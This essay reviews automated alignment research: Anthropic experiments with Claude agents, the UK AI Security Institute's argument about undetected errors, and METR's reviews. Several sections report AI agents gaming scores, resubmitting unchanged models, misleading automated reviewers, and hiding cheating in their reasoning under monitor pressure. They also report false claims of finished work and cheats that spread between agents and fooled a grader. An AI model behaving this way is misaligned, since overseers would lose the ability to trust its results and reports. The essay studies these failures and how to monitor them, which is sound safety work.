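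In two further week-long runs, twelve agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in models of 32 and 72 billion parameters. The score came from Petri and used a modified formula that doesn't fall to zero when one behaviour fails to improve. The best accepted submissions closed 22% and 39% of the gap. On the smaller model, a submission that closed 48% would have won, but the system rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests more often.

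In these experiments, a strong model trained weaker ones. If laboratories use each generation of models to align the next, the trainer may be the weaker of the two. Chen and colleagues tested this case by having Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 scores slightly lower on a general capability index, at 156 against 158. It could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72%. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5's solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own production procedure.

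The comparison favours Sonnet 5 in several ways. The early Opus 4.8 had already had some training on alignment-relevant data. The 65% is the best of more than 50 scores on a Petri audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The audit covered only ten faults, while Anthropic's production training also has to address others. Still, a somewhat weaker model achieved most of the improvement on these faults in less than three days.

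### Thirty human ideas against 150 attempts

The 28 researchers had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven faults and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. AI assistants could help them search for papers and write the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them in the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average.

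The agents' winning method, however, was the best of about 150 scored methods, while the researchers never saw a score. They couldn't see that one benchmark was lagging and adjust their method, and one low score sharply lowers the geometric mean. On reward hacking and social bias, every human idea scored zero. On power seeking, the only human idea failed the capability check. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not iterate.

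The gap on deception looks especially large in Anthropic's summary, at 85% for the agents and 20% for people, but the summary compares the average of the agents' best methods from several runs with the average of all six human ideas. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The time the agents took is better evidence of the quality of their ideas. On deception, they took 9.7 hours to beat the best human idea, trying about 30 methods in that time if the team worked at an even pace. On jailbreaks, they took 14.5 hours. For these two faults, the best untested human idea was better than the agents' first few dozen attempts, even though the agents were learning from their scores. The agents' advantage was that they could keep trying, at about $4 an hour in model usage, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

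The best human idea for deception was also very similar to the agents' winning idea. Both trained Gemma to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question. The researcher concentrated the training on prompts where Gemma gave in, while the agent added the pairs of true and false statements. The shared mechanism came from an earlier preprint, which both papers cite, but they give different titles and years for it, so at least one citation is wrong. The agents' monitors compared each paper with its code and not with the literature, so they were not set up to catch such errors.

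### What a human direction added

Chen and colleagues also used the 30 ideas as starting points. They ran the system 30 times with a human idea and 30 times without one. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully before they could change or abandon it. The two groups performed about equally well.

Measured counterfactually, the directions therefore contributed roughly nothing. Human ideas may still have contributed, since both groups had surveyed the same published research, as Chen and colleagues note. As with Newton and Leibniz, a contribution can look worthless by this measure because something else could have replaced it. The experiment tested whether one more suggestion from a researcher would add to what the agents could already read, and on these well-studied faults it added almost nothing.

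In April, assigned directions had raised the score considerably, apparently by keeping the agents on different methods. The August experiment tested this by giving each of the five agents working on jailbreaks a different human idea. The search was more varied at first, with an entropy of 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 when all five shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and most of the agents' later methods belonged to the same family. Teams without any human idea scored highest, though their lead was within the margin of error.

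The August result has better support because it rests on seven runs of each kind, while the April comparison had only one team of each. Both results may still be right, because jailbreaks have established remedies for agents to converge on and weak-to-strong supervision may have fewer.

### How original the agents' methods were

The agents mostly worked from published methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that goes back to a 2023 paper by Jerry Wei and colleagues. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The original report described the sycophancy methods as "following" the 2023 work. Chen and colleagues changed this to "building on" in a revised version, which gives the agents slightly more credit for the same methods.

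To measure originality, the team had three Claude models search the literature and give each idea two ratings from 1 to 100, one for how much it differed from earlier work and one for how much it would surprise a researcher who knew that work. Effectiveness did not count toward either rating.

| Ideas rated | Difference from earlier work | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 30 human ideas | 45 | 42 |
| 30 typical agent ideas | 37 | 33 |
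| 7 winning agent methods | 42 | 36 |

On the surprise scale, 21 to 40 means an obvious combination of standard techniques, and 41 to 60 means a non-obvious adaptation. The human average is just inside the higher band, and both agent averages are in the lower one. The differences are small, and the scores came from AI judges in the same family as the agents. But if the judges favoured ideas like their own, that bias would have helped the agents, which still scored lower than the humans.

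Agents could produce more surprising methods when required to. For sycophancy and power seeking, Chen and colleagues repeated the search but allowed training only if an AI judge rated the proposal above 60 for surprise. The winning method's surprise rating rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The new winners' benchmark scores matched or beat those of the ordinary winners. In the Petri audits, the novel power-seeking method was much safer than the ordinary one, but the novel sycophancy method barely improved on the untrained model.

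This suggests that the agents' usual reliance on published methods is more a habit than a limit on what they can do. The evidence is thin because there was only one such search per fault. The agents could also resubmit rejected proposals as often as they liked, so they may partly have learned what the judge considered surprising. And the demand for novelty came from the people who designed the experiment.

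### Removing parts to assign credit

An ablation measures how much one part of a system contributes by running the system without it. Chen and colleagues ablated the forum, the literature survey and internet access, using sycophancy as the test case.

| System | Gap closed after 150 methods |
|---|---|
| Complete | 23.3% |
| Without the forum | 17.1% |
| Without internet access, but with the survey | 29.4% |
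| Without internet access or the survey | 20.7% |

These results can't reliably divide the credit between what agents learned from one another and what they learned from earlier researchers. The forum appeared to add 6.2 points, and the survey appeared to add 8.7 points for agents without internet access, but each figure comes from a single run. When the team repeated a run without changing anything, the results varied by more than the differences in the table. Removing internet access also appeared to raise the score by 6.1 points, almost as much as the forum did, most likely because of luck.

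Repeating the ablations many times would give better estimates, but these would still understate what the agents owe to earlier researchers, because removing the survey doesn't remove what Claude learned from the same literature during training.

Ablations of the training method gave larger differences, though again from single runs. When agents could use only plain imitation of example answers, their best sycophancy method closed 6.0% of the gap. Those with complete freedom to create their own examples did no better. Allowing self-distillation, in which a model learns to match the outputs of a frozen copy of itself, raised the best result to 18.7%. With no restrictions, the best method closed 26.4%. That method also used activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal workings, to make the frozen copy less sycophantic before the model learned from it.

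The agents deserve some credit for finding a combination of self-distillation and steering that did much better than plain imitation, though both techniques were already known. The paper's byline lists only the three human researchers.

### What the checks let through

The highest of many noisy scores is, on average, above the winning method's true score, as with the lucky seeds in April. If 150 methods are equally good, the highest score will on average be about 2.65 standard deviations of noise above the true value. The error is smaller when the methods differ in quality, because the winner's high score then partly reflects its quality.

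Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. It affects the comparison with human ideas, which uses the same scores the agents worked to raise. The finding that the top methods beat the untrained models on the held-out benchmarks is unaffected, because those benchmarks weren't used to rank the methods.

The team also audited some lower-ranked methods to see whether a higher place on the leaderboard meant a safer model. On deception, a method from the middle of the ranking got an audit score of 5.4, slightly safer than the winner's 5.7. On prompt injection, the middle method produced an improvement of 6.2 points and the winner 6.6. Reaching the middle of the leaderboard clearly helped, but on this evidence climbing from there to the top gained little. With only four methods audited per fault, the team can't say why. Small models may be unable to become much safer in 30 minutes of training, or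 they may have already learned all they can from the benchmarks.

The capability check was fairly loose. It tested instruction-following on only 200 prompts, so a model that got 70% of them right had a margin of error of about 6 points in either direction. The check rejected a method only if the trained model's entire margin of error lay below the untrained model's, which takes a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but every method passed.

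Any one of these drops could be chance, but if training had no effect on instruction-following, all ten results would fall only about once in a thousand experiments, assuming they are independent. They aren't completely independent, since they share test prompts and some of the models, but the training very probably did some harm. The revised paper describes the methods as "largely preserving" general capability, where the original had "preserving", and drops "reliably" from the title. A stricter check would need more prompts, or a test of all ten results together.

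Cheating seems to have had little effect on the reported results. After each run, AI monitors searched the agents' logs, including their written reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. Some agents built training data that imitated the benchmarks, and a few tried to mislead the automated reviewers about plans that broke the rules. Only one of the 39 methods, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported winner.

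The monitors' count includes only the cheating they detect. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that they caught most of it, because Opus 4.8's attempts still tend to show up in its reasoning, but adds that this might not be true of future models. Researchers could estimate how much the monitors miss by planting known cases of cheating in the logs and checking how many are detected.

Human readers may not be a reliable backup. *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes similar experiments at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, where teams of four to six Claude agents produced a couple of hundred submissions per run. After one run, the researcher in charge reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. But questioning the agents during the run revealed that one had submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row to exploit noise in the score. In another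 case, the researcher dismissed a whole run and missed stretches of real research. The agents' descriptions of their work also became harder to understand as the runs went on.

The frozen papers in Anthropic's system partly address this, since they show what an agent planned before it had a result to defend. But the methods grew more complex during every August run, whereas in April their complexity levelled off. There were also 1,601 papers, and Chen and colleagues say the agents produced far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them.

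## The UK AI Security Institute's argument about undetected errors

Both of Anthropic's experiments gave agents a score to raise, and most of the checks existed to protect that score. Much of alignment research has no such score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, published in May 2026, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute argue that automating this kind of research could lead a laboratory to deploy a dangerous model that it believes is safe. They set aside the danger that agents might sabotage research on purpose, and think the same outcome could occur even with honest agents and careful reviewers.

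### Tasks that people misjudge

The argument starts from Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, so experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

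Bowkis and colleagues worry about *hard-to-supervise* fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Other fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture show a bus, for instance, but people recognise buses easily and can train a model to do the same. A laboratory can reduce random mistakes by averaging the judgements of more reviewers, but if the reviewers all lean the same way, adding more only makes the laboratory surer of the mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905.

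Alignment has many tasks of this kind because researchers can't directly measure what they care about. They can test a model's mathematical ability by giving it problems, but they can't safely test whether a powerful model would do serious harm by giving it the chance. They rely instead on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, readings of a model's internal activity and experiments on weaker models, and must judge how much they can infer from it about the model they plan to deploy.

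Tasks that look crisp also require such judgements. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a situation that might provoke them and interpret what the model did. Even the correctness of code can be debatable. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) examines 55 code changes that passed a benchmark's usual tests but failed a stricter test. For 32 of them, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked.

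### Two routes to a false assessment

The overall safety assessment of the next model draws on the individual studies, and could be a formal argument, a risk report or one person's judgement. To justify deployment, the assessment has to show a low risk and be calibrated, meaning that risks estimated at 1% turn out to be real about 1% of the time.

An assessment can be false because of errors in individual studies or errors in combining them. For example, an agent might conclude that a model is honest from a test that actually measures how well the model recognises tests. Combining studies can go wrong even when each one is correct within its limits, because studies that all depend on the same assumption provide much weaker evidence together than the same number of independent studies would.

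Researchers in other sciences make both kinds of error and usually recover, because later experiments expose the mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this, because an overoptimistic assessment may not be exposed until a misaligned model is deployed. They conclude that agents must do the hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time.

That conclusion is convincing for the final assessment but less so for the research leading up to it. When a method from Anthropic's April experiment failed to improve Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers learned something about their method and nobody came to harm. Laboratories can correct many errors this way while the models are weak. But they can't learn by trial and error whether the same methods still work on a model capable of causing a catastrophe.

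### What ten passes are worth

A simple example shows how much the combining step can matter. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a laboratory runs ten studies of it. A safe model passes every study. An unsafe one passes each with probability 1/3. If the studies are independent, an unsafe model passes all ten with probability $(1/3)^{10}$, or one in 59,049. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model with ten passes is unsafe is

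$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\times(1/3)^{10}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\times(1/3)^{10}+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1}\approx 0.002\%$$

If there is a 10% chance that the studies share a flaw that lets every model pass, an unsafe model passes all ten with probability $0.1+0.9\times(1/3)^{10}$, which is almost exactly 0.1. Given the same ten results, the chance that the model is unsafe is now $0.1/1.1$, or about 9%, which is more than 5,000 times the first answer.

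| Studies passed | Chance the model is unsafe, if the studies are independent | With a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9.1% |

If the studies might share a flaw, those after the fifth add almost nothing. This is a problem for automated research, because a large number of studies is what agents can most easily supply. Using different methods helps much more. If five of the ten studies use one method and five use another, and each method has an independent 10% chance of a flaw, the risk remaining after all ten pass is about 1.1%, compared with at least 9% for any number of studies that use a single method.

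The final figure depends almost entirely on the assumed 10% chance of a shared flaw. If the laboratory had assumed 1%, its final figure would have been about 1%. The ten passes do little to show which assumption is right. They are slight evidence of a flaw, since flawed studies always pass, and they raise its probability from 10% to 18%. Someone still has to estimate how likely ten papers are to share a mistake that nobody has noticed, which is itself a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task.

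Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all assume the "persona selection model", a theory that explains an AI assistant's behaviour by the character it has learned to play. If the theory is wrong, all ten may fail together. This shared assumption would be easy to find, because the papers would mention the theory. Other shared sources of error would be harder to see, such as gaps in the data that trained every agent, or biases common to the human reviewers. A group of papers can also depend on one another in a way that comparing them two at a time doesn't reveal.

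Banks made a comparable mistake before 2008. They priced bundles of mortgages using correlations from a period when house prices had only risen. The calculations fitted that data, but the loans later defaulted together.

A laboratory could reduce the problem by basing its assessment on a few key papers. But if an agent picks the papers from a collection too large for people to read, the assessment depends on the agent's judgement of which ones matter.

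### Five reasons why AI errors may be harder to catch

People also make mistakes that their colleagues miss, so the case against automation holds only if AI mistakes are worse in some way. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect this.

The first is optimisation pressure. Developers train models partly on human approval, which removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues that supports a closely related effect. They had a monitor read agents' reasoning for signs of cheating and made its verdict part of the training reward. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it.

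Agents may also make alien mistakes, which reviewers miss because no human colleague would make them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, where the model being tested can see the name. Few reviewers would think to check the filename, though anyone could change it in seconds.

Two more reasons apply to the body of research as a whole. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so their errors are likely to be more correlated than those of a human research team. Agents also produce more papers, which leaves reviewers less time for each and creates more hidden links between papers.

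Finally, solutions for superhuman systems may rest on arguments that people can't follow at all. This is the most speculative of the five, since the methods that agents invented in April were still easy to follow.

As evidence about current models, the four researchers cite convincing but false mathematical proofs, unfinished work that models oversold, and figures from two developers. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models under pressure often misrepresent their work, but not that people fail to notice, since the developers could only count the cases they detected. The four researchers also concede that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The rates change quickly from one model to the next. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated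 in Vaid's November 2026 tests, which also used coding problems with no honest way to pass.

Errors that got past a reviewer would be better evidence. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review the 55 wrong code changes at three levels of effort. The models could run the code and write their own tests. More effort helped, but every combination of model and effort accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes. The true failure rate is uncertain because many of the changes are debatable. Two of the three researchers also work for a developer of a tool that uses AI reviewers.

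### Do models make the same mistakes?

Several groups have measured the correlation that the argument predicts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices would have matched a third of the time. The most accurate models agreed most in their errors, even when different companies had built them. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two good models that both give the right answer would then both be marked wrong.

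In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. When models acted as judges without an answer key, they gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model.

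Agreement between AI reviewers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express the loss as an effective number of judges. If $n$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten judges built from small open models had a correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5. For three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5), the correlation was 0.56, and the three were worth about 1.4. If further judges were equally correlated, no number of them would be worth more than $1/0.56$, or about 1.8.

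The three leading models averaged about 92% accuracy, and their majority vote was 93% accurate, so voting helped very little. Adding weaker open models to a panel of leading ones roughly doubled its effective number of judges, but the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone. A laboratory choosing reviewers may have to give up some accuracy to get more independent judgments.

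Models seem to be least useful as checkers when they check their own work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models as solvers and checkers on nine benchmarks. Checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family and least when a model checked itself. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on questions about medical images. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, although they were not told whose answer they were judging. Hiding the answer and having the model solve the problem again did not help much, because in 79% of cases it repeated the original error or made a compatible one.

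These studies used smaller models and simpler questions than alignment research involves, so their exact numbers won't carry over. But their results are consistent enough in direction to matter for Anthropic's August experiment, where Claude models checked the work of Claude agents. A reviewer from another company would probably have been somewhat more independent, though Hossain and colleagues' results suggest the improvement would have been smaller than one might hope.

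There is also evidence that AI reviewers catch more errors together than alone. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best of eleven AI systems caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. All eleven missed the other seven, though the expected number would have been about 0.015 if the systems had missed errors independently. All seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something a reader needed, such as the statement that the paper reported every measure taken. An alignment paper can have the same fault if an agent leaves out the test cases that went badly, and a reviewer can't tell from the text.

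### Cheating that passes from agent to agent

Agents that work together can also copy one another's errors. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, mostly copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed agents not to write code to fit the test and to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

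In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. After an honest teammate warned them, 20% of agents cheated if the record carried no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82% if it marked the cheat as accepted.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a similar episode in a Google DeepMind experiment, where 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems. They correctly solved 37 in the first hour. Then one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader, and the trick spread through a shared library. Within 27 minutes, the grader had marked the other 34 as solved.

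A laboratory that counted those 34 results as separate successes would make the error in the ten-study example. But these cases support only part of the institute's argument. The agents were breaking an explicit rule, which a reviewer can detect, whereas Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with mistakes that look like good work. The extent to which cheating spread also varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time, even when it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. When Vaid connected agents in networks of 256, cheating spread on one problem and didn't appear on another. Anthropic's August agents also shared a forum, and monitors found little cheating among them.

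### Judging the work and judging the worker

If reviewers can't rely on reading the finished research, they can evaluate the process that produced it, which Carlsmith calls process-focused rather than output-focused evaluation. When the researcher is an AI, evidence about the process includes how it generalises from tasks people can check to tasks they can't, and what interpretability tools show about its internal workings. Reviewers depend more on this evidence when they can tell less from the output.

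Records of a single study can also help. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) identifies four faults in automated research systems that readers may not see in the finished paper: badly chosen benchmarks, test data that leaked into training, misused measures, and reporting only the best of many results. According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), audits of the manuscripts alone separated sound work from flawed work with 53.7% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. Accuracy rose to 81.5% when the audits included records of how the system had done the work. This strongly supports keeping provenance records, though nearly one verdict in five was still wrong. A model's written reasoning is valuable in such a record, but newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down.

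How much people have to check also depends on what they have delegated. *Automation collapse*, which Irving and colleagues wrote before the May paper, describes several levels of delegation.

| Level | What the AI does | What people rely on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fills in the details of a safety method that people designed | Their own understanding of the method |
| 2 | Invents the method | Tests of the models that the method produces |
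| 3 | Invents the method and explains why it works | Their own check of the explanation, as well as the tests |
| 4 | Decides for itself when it is right | The AI's judgement |

*Automation collapse* argues that Level 2 saves less human work than it seems to, even though nobody has to understand the method. People who accept a method because it passed their tests rely on the whole arrangement of agent, workspace and tests to catch any unsafe result. Because people designed that arrangement, it is itself a Level 1 safety method and needs the same justification as any other. In April, for example, the researchers could trust a high score only after they had found out how agents were exploiting the datasets and the scoring server.

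Level 3 avoids this but requires people to judge unfamiliar arguments and new kinds of experiment. One commenter questioned whether Level 3 is really different. Another made the fair point that a person finding an AI's argument convincing is also only a test result, and that somebody needs a reason to think convincing arguments are usually correct. This brings the problem back to hard-to-supervise tasks.

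### The case for starting with scored tasks

Carlsmith is more optimistic than the institute's researchers, mainly because some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. In the easiest kind, success means a number goes up, as in both Anthropic experiments. Work that resembles ordinary empirical science is harder to evaluate because people have to interpret the results, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments. The hardest kind is conceptual research, such as deciding which dangers matter or whether a whole safety strategy makes sense. People can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing, and they often keep disagreeing, as they do in philosophy.

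Carlsmith proposes automating the first two kinds and using the resulting labour to make the third easier to check. Thousands of automated researchers could test ways of supervising AI, study how training carries over to new situations and improve interpretability tools. They would only have to match the best human experts, so people wouldn't yet need to judge superhuman work. Commercial pressure should also help, because companies that want AI to design drugs or business strategies need ways to evaluate fuzzy work too. Carlsmith warns that those methods could arrive too late for alignment.

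The two Anthropic experiments suggest the first step of this plan is feasible. They provide less support for the second, because neither asked agents to decide what to measure. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to take over that choice eventually, and a flaw in a measure an agent invented would then affect every study that used it.

Carlsmith accepts that turning many experiments into one judgement of risk is partly conceptual work, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. They disagree about whether people can do enough of that work themselves until they have AI researchers they can trust. If people can, it makes sense to start with scored tasks. Otherwise, they would need AI help with the judgements they can't yet check.

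Another objection is that people will be less credulous than the argument assumes. Reviewers who know that AI research contains hidden errors will discount all of it, even if they can't tell which papers are bad. A million AI papers might then shift their opinions only as much as a few thousand human ones. On this view, the AI research would probably waste a lot of effort but create little false confidence.

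That may well describe careful reviewers, who in the ten-study example allow for a shared flaw and end up at 9%. Their estimate is calibrated, but few people would deploy a powerful model with a 9% chance of scheming, and more studies of the same kind won't lower that estimate. Discounting also won't reliably prevent overconfidence when people have a strong reason to stop doing it. A company in a hurry, for example, could still get a low figure by deciding that the shared flaw is less likely than it had thought.

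A narrower objection comes from engineering, where testers of complex machines routinely measure how many of the relevant situations they have covered. Alignment researchers could do the same, replacing part of one large judgement with a count. They would still have to judge whether a test is relevant to how a model behaves when it isn't being tested, and how to combine results that share an assumption.

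### Training agents for work that people can't grade

If human approval is unreliable on these tasks, agents trained on it will learn the reviewers' mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues consider two alternatives.

One approach is generalisation, which means training agents on tasks that people can grade and relying on the skill to carry over. Suppose the task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. A laboratory could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it learns what makes models honest or dishonest. But if those tests measure honesty badly, the agent may learn only to predict bad tests. The laboratory can't find out by grading the agent's experimental designs, because it can't grade them reliably. It would need either a theory that predicts when skills carry over or a better way to grade.

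The other alternative, scalable oversight, aims to improve grading. It uses AI to help people supervise work they couldn't judge alone, usually by breaking it into smaller questions. In a debate, for instance, two AI systems argue over a claim until they narrow the dispute to one point that a person can decide. This works best when the claim follows logically from its parts. A safety assessment instead relies on probabilities that may all be wrong for the same reason, and existing methods have no good way to combine them. Some of the smaller questions would also remain fuzzy, such as how much people can learn about a large model from an experiment on a small one that was deliberately made to misbehave. Breaking up the task still helps if people judge the pieces better than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment.

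The four researchers propose three ways to test whether oversight catches errors. Experts could set tasks that they can grade but non-experts can't, then measure how much a form of oversight improves the non-experts' judgement. One team could plant errors in a collection of papers while another, with AI help, tries to find them. Agents could also attempt research questions that people have already answered in work the models haven't seen. The personas test by Kirgis and colleagues was similar to this third method, and it worked because the reviewers had done the original research.

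Testing a complete safety assessment would be harder. Researchers would need a model they already knew was scheming, to see whether the assessment detected it. They could deliberately train one to scheme, but they would have to judge how closely it resembled a model that had learned to scheme by accident.

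## METR's outside reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published reviews of two Anthropic claims that outsiders can rarely examine. The first was Anthropic's account of how much AI was speeding up its research, which raises the question of credit for a whole laboratory rather than a single paper. The second was its argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, a real example of an overall safety assessment. Anthropic had a say in what METR could publish in both cases, so readers had to take part of METR's reasoning on trust.

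### How METR measured the speed-up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the work. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free model usage.

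The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. METR estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the scores gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes this judgement to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

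Access to unreleased models affected what could be concluded about Anthropic's pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models' scores rule that out.

The index covers well-specified tasks, so the result is weak evidence about alignment research. A laboratory could double its pace on such tasks without speeding up its work on fuzzy questions. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

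### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

The 80% refers to the acceleration, and AI's share of all current progress is much smaller. If $s$ is the new pace divided by the old one, the acceleration is $s-1$, and AI's share of the total is

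$$\frac{0.8\,(s-1)}{s}$$

| New pace, compared with the old | Part of the pace that AI added | AI's share of current progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.24 | 18% |
| 1.9 times | 0.72 | 38% |
| 3 times | 1.6 | 53% |

These shares are somewhat too low, because researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period. They are also counterfactual, so people's share isn't simply the remainder. Anthropic would have been slower without AI, but most of the work would have stopped without people. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

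### Why AI's share of the code is a poor measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This figure measures Claude's share of merged code, not its share of the research.

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, half of them spent coding, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The project now takes 50 + 5 = 55 hours, so it is only about 1.8 times faster. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the other 50 hours would remain, so the project would be only twice as fast.

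Anthropic has also reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If every project needed as much code as before, that would mean eight times as many projects, but by the simple calculation, the rest of the work leaves time for only twice as many. Either researchers were producing code they would not have bothered to write before, or AI was using more lines to do the same job.

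Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with the analysis, estimated what the extra code was worth. In a standard economic model, a researcher's output grows by a factor of

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

where $M$ is the growth in code and $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. With $M=8$ and $\beta=0.5$, $U$ is about 2.8. This is above the limit of 2 because the model lets researchers partly replace other work with more code, for instance by running an extra experiment instead of thinking longer about which one to run.

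The estimate falls if AI writes wordier code. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task. AI probably also speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Correcting for both lowers Kwa's estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. Some of the new code may also be barely useful, such as a tool that METR staff made to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks.

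Research also needs computing power, so doubling what each researcher can do doesn't double the laboratory's pace. Kwa therefore raises the labour factor to the power of 0.55, following a rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The last row below shows the result for both estimates.

| What grew at Anthropic | Simplest model | With both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8 times | 8 times |
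| Code, allowing for wordiness | 8 times | 4.4 times |
| A researcher's output | 2.8 times | 1.8–2.1 times |
| Pace of research and development | 1.8 times | 1.4–1.5 times |

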